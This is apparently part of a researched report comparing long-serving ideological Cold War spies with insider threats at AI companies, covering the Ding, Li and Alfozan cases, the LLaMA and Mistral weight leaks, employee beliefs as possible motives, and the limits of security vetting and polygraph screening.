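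Investigators began to uncover the Cambridge group in 1951, when Soviet cables decrypted by the Venona project led them to the diplomat Donald Maclean. Philby, then stationed in Washington, knew about the search and arranged for Maclean to be warned. Maclean fled to Moscow with Guy Burgess, another Cambridge spy, who had been living in Philby's house. MI6 suspected Philby and forced him out, but nobody had enough evidence for a court. In 1955 the foreign secretary told Parliament that he had no reason to conclude that Philby was a traitor. MI6 later took him back as an informant while he worked as a journalist in Beirut. In 1962, soon after a Soviet defector had added to the suspicion, an old friend, Flora Solomon, revealed that Philby had tried to recruit her in the 1930s. When an MI6 officer confronted him in January 1963, Philby partly confessed, then escaped to Moscow.

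The other two members of the group stayed out of public view for longer. Anthony Blunt had worked for MI5, the domestic security service, during the war. John Cairncross had worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. MI5 found Cairncross's notes in Burgess's flat in 1951, and he left government service, but he didn't confess to spying until 1964. Blunt confessed the same year in return for immunity, after Michael Straight, an American he had helped to recruit, named him. None of the five faced trial. The Soviet Union paid them no regular salary, although their handlers covered some expenses and sent Philby money when he was out of work.

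### Norwood, Myers and Rocha

Melita Norwood held a much humbler job than Philby, as a secretary at a British metals research association. She passed papers to Moscow from about 1937 until she retired in 1972. The association did work for Britain's atomic bomb project, so its files included uranium research. She was a convinced Communist who said she had wanted to protect the Soviet system, not to make money. The British authorities missed several chances to stop her. In 1938 MI5 broke up her spy ring but did not follow up clues to her identity in its leader's notebook. Officials cleared her for sensitive work in 1945. By 1965 MI5 suspected her, but it did not question her because doing so might have revealed its methods. Her secret came out because Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who had spent years copying files by hand, defected to Britain with his notes in 1992. The public learned about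 her in 1999, when she was 87, and the government decided not to prosecute.

Kendall Myers taught at the same Johns Hopkins school that Montes and Velazquez attended, a coincidence that Popkin raises on SpyCast. Myers admired the Cuban revolution and disliked American policy toward it. Cuban intelligence recruited him and his wife Gwendolyn in 1979, after he had visited the island, and encouraged him to find a government job. He got a top secret clearance at the State Department in 1985 and later became a senior intelligence analyst on Europe. He preferred to work from memory or notes, though he sometimes took documents home. The couple received little beyond expenses. Myers retired in 2007, and two years later an undercover FBI agent posing as a Cuban officer approached him in the street with a birthday greeting and a cigar. The couple met the agent several times and told him a great deal.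 Myers is serving a life sentence, and officials have never fully explained what first led them to him.

Victor Manuel Rocha fell for a similar trick. He joined the State Department in 1981, served on the National Security Council and in Havana, and was ambassador to Bolivia when his diplomatic career ended in 2002. He later advised the US military command for Latin America. For years he presented himself as a firm conservative. In 2022 and 2023 he told an undercover FBI agent that he had worked for Cuba for decades, praised Fidel Castro and called the United States "the enemy". He pleaded guilty in 2024 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors did not show that Cuba had paid him, and they have not said publicly what secrets he passed. Félix Rodríguez, a former CIA officer, has said that a Cuban defector told him in 2006 that Rocha was a Cuban spy. Rodríguez thought the claim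 was meant to smear a good anti-Communist, and says the CIA was equally sceptical when he passed it on.

### Did belief keep them hidden?

The table also includes two men who spied mainly for money, Hanssen of the FBI and Aldrich Ames of the CIA. It lists the years each person worked for a foreign service separately from the years they had inside access, because the first number can be much larger.

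| Spy | Main motive | Access | Years as a spy | Years with inside access | Payment | Checks passed | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montes | Opposition to US policy in Latin America | Senior military intelligence analyst | About 17 | 16 | None | Background checks, two reviews, one polygraph | Decoded radio messages, matched to travel records |
| Philby | Communism | Senior MI6 officer | About 29 | 11 | Expenses and some cash | Minimal vetting, interrogation | An old friend's tip and a defector |
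| Maclean, Burgess, Blunt, Cairncross | Communism | Diplomacy, MI5, codebreaking | About 8 to 17 | Similar | Mostly expenses | Minimal vetting | Decoded cables, flight, a former recruit, papers left in a flat |
| Norwood | Communism | Secretary in metals research | About 35 | About 35, with atomic papers mainly in the 1940s | Little or none | Clearance in 1945 | A defector's notes |
| Myers | Sympathy for Cuba | State Department analyst | About 30 | 22 with top secret clearance | Mostly expenses | Clearance and reviews | FBI sting, original lead unclear |
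| Rocha | Sympathy for Cuba | Diplomat and ambassador | About 42 | 21, plus later advisory work | None shown | Clearance and reviews | FBI sting after earlier information |
| Ames | Money | CIA officer | 9 | 9 | Up to $2.5 million | Two polygraphs | Investigation of lost agents, bank records |
| Hanssen | Money | FBI supervisor | About 22, with long breaks | About 22 | Over $600,000 | Background checks, no polygraph | A file bought from a former KGB officer |

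The believers generally lasted longer than Ames, but belief is not necessary for a long career. Hanssen's career spanned more than two decades, although he was active for only about ten years of it. Herbig includes the US Navy radioman John Walker, who sold secrets for about as long, until his former wife reported him. Professional handlers may again help explain these long careers, since everyone in the table had an intelligence service that could train them, arrange safe contact and tell them when to stop.

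Most of the believers did their official jobs well. Rocha became an ambassador, and some colleagues expected Philby to run MI6. But Burgess drank heavily, and the Washington embassy had sent him back to England in disgrace a few weeks before he fled. Ames had a drinking problem and a mediocre record. Neither man's employer discovered the spying because of these faults. Good performers are common among these cases partly because an employee who performs badly enough loses the job and the access. Good work is also useless as a warning sign, because most employees with excellent records are not spies.

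Montes took modest amounts, but others in the group took much more. The Cambridge spies handed over thousands of documents during the war, sometimes by the bagful, and Hanssen handed over thousands of pages, according to Stars and Stripes. Montes also kept to her own subject more carefully than Myers did. In his final 14 months at the State Department, Myers opened more than 200 intelligence reports about Cuba, although he worked on Europe. Somebody reviewing his computer use might have asked why, but Montes was a Cuba specialist, so her reading about Cuba would have looked normal.

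None of the believers gave themselves away by spending money they couldn't account for. Montes owned one modest apartment. Financial checks would have found little in such cases, and the Ames case suggests that even visible wealth can take years to attract proper attention. Ames bought a house for $540,000 in cash and drove a Jaguar to work. Colleagues noticed and the CIA made some inquiries, but he spied for almost nine years.

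Defectors, intercepted messages and personal tips exposed most of these people. Ames is the clearest exception, since CIA investigators caught him partly by comparing his bank deposits with his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. They were already searching for a spy because so many of the agency's Soviet agents had been arrested or killed. Blunt, in Britain, is a stranger exception, because he was exposed when Straight anticipated a routine background check in the United States. The White House was considering Straight for a post in 1963, and he came forward before the FBI had asked him any questions.

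Routine records could help identify a spy whom routine checks had missed. Decoded messages gave investigators only a description of Montes, which they matched to her using a travel database. Somebody had also reported or suspected Montes, Philby, Norwood and Rocha years before the evidence became conclusive. The same was true of Hanssen, whose brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, had raised concerns in 1990. Nobody has counted how many similar warnings concerned innocent people, so it is impossible to say how seriously an employer should have taken any one of them.

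### The spies who are missing

People remember these cases because they lasted for decades, so we can't tell from them how long a typical believer lasts. Believers who lost their nerve after a month, or whose first contact turned out to be an FBI agent, get less attention.

Luck alone would also produce a few long careers, even if none of these spies had any special talent. Suppose exposure depended entirely on outside events, such as the arrival of a defector, and each spy had a 5 percent chance of being exposed each year. About 44 percent would still be in place after 16 years and 21 percent after 30. With a 10 percent chance, 19 percent would remain after 16 years and 4 percent after 30. A long career may therefore be due more to how rarely the other side's secrets come to light than to the spy's skill or sincerity.

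Some spies were exposed because someone else was caught. The Washington Post reports that the FBI first heard of Velazquez in late 2002, when Montes described her to investigators. Velazquez had worked for the US government's foreign aid agency since 1989 with a top secret clearance. If the charges against her are true, no check in those 13 years revealed that she was a Cuban agent. If Montes had escaped or refused to talk, Velazquez might have stayed undetected until she retired.

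Other spies probably were never caught. Smithsonian Magazine's *When the FBI Spent Decades Hunting for a Soviet Spy* describes the bureau's long and damaging search for a spy in its own ranks, which began with a tip from a KGB officer in 1962. Many years later, a former KGB man said that the spy had existed and had retired to Queens. Theodore Hall, a physicist who gave Moscow atomic bomb secrets, was identified in the Venona cables but never charged. The people who stayed hidden may have been more careful than Montes, stopped sooner, or worked for services from which nobody defected.

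The sample is also of little use for understanding believers who act alone, because every believer in the table had a foreign government that wanted them to stay in place and helped them do so. Someone who only wants to make a secret public has less reason to wait. Edward Snowden, who gave NSA documents to journalists in 2013, identified himself within days of the first story. A lone employee might still spend years deciding or preparing, but would have no handler whose messages an intelligence agency could decode and no file in a foreign archive for a defector to copy.

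## Could it happen at an AI company?

No publicly known case at an AI company involves someone leaking model weights, over a long period, and out of belief. Each of the five closest cases has been proved to have at most one of these three features. In three of them, engineers at Google, xAI and OpenAI took secrets or are accused of trying to. In the other two, people leaked model weights that Meta and the French company Mistral had given them access to.

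### Three engineers

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He began taking files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. They covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors did not list model weights among the stolen secrets. By early 2023 Ding was acting as chief executive of his own AI company in China while Google still employed him, and he told investors that he could copy and adapt Google's designs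 to make an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, about 19 months after the first uploads and shortly before he resigned.

Some of what Ding wrote sounds patriotic. In late 2023 he applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, saying he planned to help China reach the international level in computing power. But anyone seeking Chinese government support had an obvious reason to write that, and Ding also wanted his company to succeed. One of his lawyers told the jury that he never used the documents, transferred them or tried to sell them, according to *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

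In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires an intention to benefit a foreign state, or knowledge that the theft would. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence of that intention or knowledge was too weak. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a company in China is not the government of China. The jury and the judge heard the same evidence but disagreed about whom Ding meant to help, so motives coded from a court file may be unreliable.

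The theft convictions stand, although Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four entities connected with a Chinese start-up investor. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them.

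Xuechen Li's alleged theft was much quicker. Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, and had access to its whole range of technology, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*. xAI alleges that he copied its files on July 25, 2025. He finished selling about $7 million of his shares back to the company that same day, as Keegan reports in *Musk's xAI sues former employee, alleging theft of trade secrets*. Three days later he resigned to take a job at OpenAI.

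xAI sued Li that August. It says he admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). His own lawyer agreed in September that the court would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself. The FBI was investigating too, so anything Li said in the civil case could be used by prosecutors, and xAI could argue that his silence counted against him. Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* explains this dilemma. xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost for good in June 2026. The judge ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything or that its staff knew he might have, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit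 Against OpenAI* (2026). Nothing in the allegations against Li suggests loyalty to a country or cause. If they are true, he is the typical company thief, someone who takes material to the next job.

Of these cases, only Abdulrahman Alfozan's may have involved loyalty to a country, and nobody has shown that it did. Alfozan, a Saudi national, became an engineer at OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that around September 28, 2026, he hid an audio recorder in a conference room where executives discussed confidential research and strategy. He had no authority to attend those meetings, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Forlini reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026) that an OpenAI team found the recorder two days later while sweeping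 the room for listening devices.

The FBI says security cameras recorded Alfozan checking behind the conference room's television on October 5, after OpenAI had removed the device. Forlini calls this a breakdown in security. It might also have been useful to investigators, since OpenAI was coordinating the timing of his dismissal with the FBI, which arrested him on October 9. He is charged with intercepting conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have since alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

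The evidence about loyalty comes mainly from messages. Prosecutors say that throughout 2025 and 2026 Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to come home and work on a national AI project. In May this person allegedly wrote, "Saudi needs you more then the US!", and Alfozan allegedly replied "100". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) relays these details from WIRED. Prosecutors also say that a Saudi military official bought tickets for Alfozan's wife and infant son to leave the United States, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). If all of this is true, Saudi officials wanted him and he was at least open to going. But taking a job in Saudi Arabia is legal, and the messages don't show whom the recordings were for.

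Alfozan has not stood trial. A magistrate judge first held him as a flight risk, then agreed on November 24 to release him on a $1 million bond. His lawyers had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors answered that their investigation was not complete, and on December 3 they asked the court to return him to custody, as KQED reported in *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

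### Two leaks of weights

Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA in February 2023 and sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta kept approving researchers and acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its process. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker or established a motive. The files spread even though the largest model had 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

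In January 2024 an anonymous user posted an unfamiliar model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. Mistral may have used the watermark to identify the customer. Mensch did not demand that Hugging Face take the files down and suggested, apparently in good humour, that the person who posted them might credit Mistral.

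These leaks do not necessarily contradict the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found no confirmed public theft of weights. In both cases the company had already sent the file outside its own systems, and a recipient passed it on. They are the only well-known examples of people with authorized access releasing weights to the public. Enthusiasm for open models and a desire to show off are both plausible motives in each case.

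| Case | Were weights taken? | Was belief the main motive? | Did it take months or years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | No, chip and data-centre documents | Not proved, and he was starting a company | Yes, about 19 months |
| Li, xAI | The allegations concern code and confidential files | Nothing suggests it | No, a few days |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | No sign of it, according to OpenAI | Not proved | The alleged recording lasted days |
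| LLaMA, Meta | Yes | Unknown | No, about a week after release |
| "Miqu", Mistral | Yes, an older model | Unknown, possibly enthusiasm | Unknown |

The known cases are probably the clumsy ones, since a more careful engineer with the same access might not have been caught and so would not appear in the table. The ruling that cleared Ding of espionage described his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

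### What a belief does and doesn't show

Many people who work on AI hold strong views about who should control it and what it should be for. Holding such a view is not evidence that someone intends to leak. Suppose that 300 of a lab's 1,000 staff strongly hold one of these views, and that everyone who leaks out of belief is among those 300. At the highest of the three rates used earlier, one new insider a year for every 10,000 people, and with 36 percent of insiders acting from belief, about one believer in 1,700 would become an insider of this kind over five years. At the middle rate, about one in 17,000 would. A lab that treated the belief as a warning sign would suspect thousands of loyal people for every real leaker, and would teach its staff to keep quiet about what they think.

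Evidence about staff opinion is also patchy. Surveys usually cover all AI researchers, including academics, and measure opinions rather than intentions. Open letters and resignations reveal only the views of people willing to speak up, and a patient insider would probably hide their politics, as Philby and Rocha did. We can still examine whether each belief gives a person a reason to leak weights, and who would end up with them.

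### Loyalty to a country

Nobody has surveyed lab employees about their loyalty to foreign governments, and such a survey would be unlikely to get honest answers. Figures on where staff come from are a poor substitute. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37 percent in the United States. This shows that labs depend on foreign talent, but not whom a given researcher would choose to help.

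An employee attached to another country can act on that attachment lawfully in many ways, such as moving there, taking a job with a company or university, or arguing publicly against policies that seem hostile to that country. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote publicly that Anthropic's statements about China accounted for about 40 percent of the decision.

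Leaking weights would serve loyalty to a country more directly than it would serve most other beliefs. The recipient would be a government, or a company close to one, with the computing power to run the model. It would also have good reason to keep the theft secret, because a state gets the most from a copy that its rivals don't know it has. The employee could keep being useful after the first theft, so loyalty to a country is the belief that best fits a slow leak. The main reason such a leak might not happen is that the same government might get almost as much by hiring the employee. The messages in the Alfozan case read like a job offer, though they may turn out to mean other things too.

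### The view that models should be open to all

Support for open models is common and respectable in AI. Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, argued for years that society would be safer if many people could inspect and improve the same models, and several companies publish weights as a matter of policy. People inside the companies that do not publish them disagree about the question. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a public question-and-answer session that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on this, and that not all of his colleagues agreed. That August, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, its first since GPT-2 in 2019, so an employee who had patiently argued for openness there would have seen some progress.

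Someone who leaked weights for this reason would release them to everybody. In the short term, this works. Within a couple of weeks of the LLaMA leak, programmers had adapted the smallest version to run on an ordinary laptop, and a large community was soon building on Meta's models. Meta released the next generation for anyone to download in July 2023, although it might well have done so without the leak.

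But a leak serves openness less well than an official release does. A leaked model comes without a licence, so universities and companies can't use it without legal risk. It usually lacks the documentation and training data that supporters of open source care about. The leak also gives the lab a reason to cut off outside researchers it used to trust. A supporter of openness can instead work for a company that publishes its models, which may be why nobody has yet found such a person secretly copying weights for years. Someone with this motive also has little reason to leak slowly, because publishing a model once is enough.

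### Objections to military use and to safety conduct

Objection to military work has the best-documented history. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. The following year, after Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons, around 300 of DeepMind's London staff sought to join a union. In February 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. It backed Anthropic, a competitor, in refusing to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned in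 March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

Leaking the weights would work against the aims of nearly all of these people. A lab that controls its model can refuse a customer or write limits into a contract, but once the weights are public, any army can use them. Giving the weights to a foreign government would only change which military benefits. An objector who wants to expose what a company has agreed to do needs the contract, not the weights.

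Worries about safety are at least as widespread. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI leads to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Some lab employees have left over such concerns. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

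Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* the next month. They asked companies to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish those who went public after other channels had failed. They also accepted that companies should be able to protect their trade secrets, so even people seeking more freedom to disclose saw no need to give away the technology. The limits on what staff may disclose are still contested, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 showed.

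Someone who fears that criminals or terrorists will misuse AI has an especially strong reason not to leak weights, because a thief can remove the model's trained refusals and run it unmonitored. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast should expect a leak to speed up the companies that are behind. Leaking documents can have a different effect. In May 2024 Vox published exit agreements that let OpenAI take back departing employees' shares if they criticized the company, and OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms. Whether or not the disclosure was justified, it helped the people who objected to the terms and gave no one else access to a model.

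### Fear of concentrated power

Some employees worry more about a few people controlling AI than about AI going wrong. The concern is well established at OpenAI, whose 2018 charter promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that its nonprofit parent should keep control. People with this concern can act on it lawfully through lawsuits, by supporting regulation or by working for a smaller company.

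Theodore Hall, a young physicist who gave Moscow atomic bomb secrets in the 1940s, explained half a century later that he had thought an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous. An AI researcher could reason the same way about a single company or government controlling the most powerful AI. The researcher might leak the weights to a rival lab, another country or the public, depending on whom they trusted to balance that power.

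The argument is stronger for a bomb design than for model weights. A country that learned to build one bomb could keep building them, but a copied model matches the leading lab's best only until that lab has a new one. The biggest models also need a lot of computing power, so other large companies and governments would be best placed to use a leaked copy at scale. A leak might therefore spread control from one organisation to a few. It would also help groups with no interest in a balance of power. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 73 percent of researchers had substantial or extreme concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and the same percentage were as worried about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. A researcher with both worries would have to weigh one against the other before deciding that a leak was justified.

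Even so, fear of concentrated power could become a stronger reason to leak if one lab pulled far ahead. An employee who believed that a few executives were about to gain control over a government would care little that the leaked copy would soon be out of date. Leaking the weights still might not help, since a public warning with evidence would reach the courts, the press and legislators before anyone could put the model to use.

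### Concern for the AI systems themselves

A few people think that AI systems may have experiences that matter morally, or may soon have them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, by Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues, reports a 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers when such systems would exist. The median estimates were a 1 percent chance by the end of 2024, 25 percent by 2034 and 70 percent by 2100. These estimates do not show how many researchers would take a risk for an AI system's sake.

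Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, is the best-known AI company employee to have disclosed confidential material out of belief. In 2022 he came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and he published a transcript of conversations with it. Google put him on leave and then dismissed him for breaching confidentiality. He acted under his own name, and the transcript was the evidence he thought the public needed.

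Someone who wanted to rescue a model from deletion would have a reason to take its weights. They might send them to a sympathetic archive or simply keep them on their own hard drive. Labs can remove this motive fairly easily. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This adds a little security work, because the lab has to guard retired files it could otherwise have destroyed. A leak would also be a poor way to protect a model from mistreatment, since strangers could make any number of copies and do whatever they liked to them.

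So only loyalty to a country clearly gives a person a reason to leak weights over a long period. A commitment to openness gives a reason to publish them once, and the other beliefs mostly give reasons not to leak them or to disclose something else. This is only partly reassuring, because people don't always act consistently with their beliefs, and anger may matter more than logic. Disgruntlement was common among the American spies who volunteered, and a researcher who feels that a company has betrayed its principles may want to hurt it without considering who would benefit. A recruiter can also use a false cover story to convince someone that leaking serves their beliefs.

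### Does the Cold War evidence carry over?

The clearest difference between a frontier lab and the agencies where Montes and Ames worked is the lab's higher staff turnover. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits and 67 percent of OpenAI's were still there after two years. If those rates continued, 17 percent and 4 percent of a group of recruits would remain after 16 years, the length of Montes's career at the DIA. An employee with a secret reason to stay would last longer than average, but a career as long as hers would still be conspicuous. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so nobody could yet have worked at either for 16 years. Eight people left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), and Judge Rita Lin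 saw nothing improper in OpenAI's hiring them.

A betrayal can, however, continue through several changes of job. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and committed Communist, began passing atomic research to the Soviet Union in 1941 while working in Britain. He continued in New York and at Los Alamos, and was still doing so at a British laboratory in the late 1940s. Each move gave him new information to pass on. An AI researcher who changes labs every two or three years could do the same, and would arrive at each one with an excellent reference and no long record for the security staff to examine.

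Job mobility also gives foreign states an alternative to spying that they lacked in the Cold War. Cuba could not openly hire an American military analyst. A foreign AI company can recruit from a frontier lab, and California, where several of the labs have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. New recruits can't lawfully take confidential files with them, but they keep what they know. If a state can get much of the know-how this way, it has less need of a spy who stays for decades, though it still can't lawfully get the weights by hiring people.

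High pay weakens the financial motive for theft, but the Li case suggests that this protection is limited. If xAI's account is right, Li copied its files on the day he finished collecting his money. Shares give employees an interest in their company's success, but that interest weakens once they sell them. People with several million dollars can also afford to lose their jobs, which makes it easier for them to resign on principle and perhaps to take a risk for something they believe in.

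Secrets lose value faster at an AI lab than at an intelligence service because models are soon outdated. Exposing an undercover officer's name is dangerous for as long as the officer is alive, but a two-year-old language model may be worse than models anyone can download. Montes could wait for the right information to reach her, whereas a patient insider at a lab has to keep delivering, and each delivery is another chance of being caught.

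AI researchers' strong convictions make the comparison look closer, especially with the spies of the 1930s and 1940s. Like the Cambridge spies and Hall, many are young, gifted and convinced that their work will shape the century. Unlike Philby, they can say what they think at work. Open argument gives people a way to act on a conviction before they start hiding it, and most of the lawful protests described above had no equivalent inside MI6 or the DIA. But it can also make a potential leaker harder to notice, because an unusual opinion attracts no attention in an office where a third of the staff might sign an open letter.

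AI labs have weaker security traditions than intelligence agencies, though perhaps no weaker than MI6 had when it relied on a conversation with Kim Philby's father to vet him. The labs grew out of a research culture that prized sharing. In 2025, a former OpenAI engineer said that much of the company's code sat in one shared repository. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that, after Alfozan's arrest, researchers said AI companies needed tighter controls on what employees can reach. The rate of spying among Americans with security clearances is based on people the government had already screened, some of them several times. Most lab employees haven't been through similar screening, which is another reason to expect a higher rate among them.

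Labs have one advantage the DIA lacked with Montes, because anyone who copies weights has to move a very large file through computers that can record the transfer. But a lab has no defectors or codebreakers of its own to expose a long-serving spy. It would have to hope that someone in government learned of the spy and was willing to tell the lab.

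## Can vetting keep such people out?

A lab can't count on a defector or a codebreaker to expose a long-serving spy, so it has good reason to vet its staff. Vetting means checking a person's background, contacts and conduct before giving them access, and again while they have it. Most proposals for vetting AI staff start from the US government's security clearance system. That system is fairly good at finding debts, crimes and lies, but much worse at finding beliefs, most of which it is designed not to investigate.

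### What investigators look for

An applicant for a clearance first fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, arrests, drug use and mental health. Investigators confirm the person's identity and compare the answers with police, court, credit, school and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and acquaintances such as colleagues and neighbours. An official called an adjudicator then weighs the results.

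Records contain little about people's beliefs. The questionnaire covers associations, but mainly with groups that use or support terrorism or political violence. Interviews are more promising, because a friend or colleague may have heard the applicant talk about politics. But someone still has to judge what those remarks mean, and Montes passed vetting even though a former colleague had told investigators she was disloyal.

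Adjudicators across the US government apply the 13 guidelines in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD-4. Ten of them mainly concern money, crime, alcohol, drugs, sexual behaviour, psychological conditions, honesty, outside activities, computer misuse and the handling of protected information. Debts and embarrassing secrets matter to adjudicators partly because they leave a person open to bribery or blackmail. A belief might come up under the other three guidelines, which cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference.

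The allegiance guideline states that "there is no positive test for allegiance", so adjudicators look for warning signs such as support for espionage, sabotage or terrorism, or sympathy with people who commit them. They can excuse brief involvement that came from curiosity or academic interest. Henderson (2019), who writes about clearances, points out that this guideline concerns unlawful speech and action, and that most of what people think of as loyalty falls under the guidelines on foreign influence and foreign preference.

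Under the foreign influence guideline, adjudicators consider relatives, friends, business interests and property abroad, and whether the country concerned is known to seek American secrets. Much of this is about pressure, since a government might threaten an employee's parents. But the guideline also covers a person's own desire to help another country, which is the closest thing in SEAD-4 to the motive of a spy like Montes.

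An engineer who thinks everyone should have the weights could pass all 13 of the guidelines used for US security clearances. The guidelines are meant to protect the United States, not a company's property, and the engineer may be a patriotic American with no foreign ties. A lab could add its own questions about who should control AI, but many of its loyal staff may hold the same opinions as the engineer. California law also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities.

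Vetting can still catch some believers through their lies. Someone who already works for a foreign intelligence service has contacts, and perhaps a trip, to hide on the questionnaire. An investigator who discovers the omission doesn't need to know the reason for it, because SEAD-4 treats deliberate falsification as a serious concern in itself. This doesn't help against a believer acting alone, who has no such contacts or travel to hide.

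Nearly everyone who goes through the US security clearance process comes out with access. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record the director of the Defense Department's clearance hearings office telling a March 2026 meeting that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. This doesn't make the process useless, since people with obvious problems may never apply, and nobody knows how many spies it deters.

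### The polygraph and the problem of rare cases

Some agencies also use a polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily signs while an examiner asks questions. In security screening, questions such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" are about what someone has done, so an employee who has decided to leak but hasn't started can truthfully answer no.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is the standard review of the evidence on polygraphs. Its committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of which tested people about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. In those conditions, polygraph tests distinguished lies from truth well above chance, though well below perfection. The committee expected them to do worse in screening, where the questions are vague and don't concern a particular event. It also worried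 that a trained spy could learn to beat the test.

The committee then worked through an example with 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy of 0.90, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It thought real screening could not be that accurate. If examiners set the test to catch 80 percent of the spies, 1,606 people fail, of whom eight are spies and 1,598 are loyal. If examiners set it to spare loyal employees, only 41 people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

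Real insiders are probably much rarer than one in 1,000. The next table keeps the committee's error rates and changes only how common insiders are. Each of its lower three rows uses one of the three rates given earlier for a lab, added up over five years, assuming that everyone who turns stays in the job.

| Insiders among the people tested | Loyal people who fail for each insider caught, sensitive setting | Loyal people who fail for each insider caught, strict setting |
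|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the committee's example) | 200 | 20 |
| 1 in 2,000 (highest lab rate) | 400 | 39 |
| 1 in 20,000 (middle lab rate) | 4,000 | 390 |
| 1 in 300,000 (known rate for Americans with clearances) | 60,000 | 5,900 |

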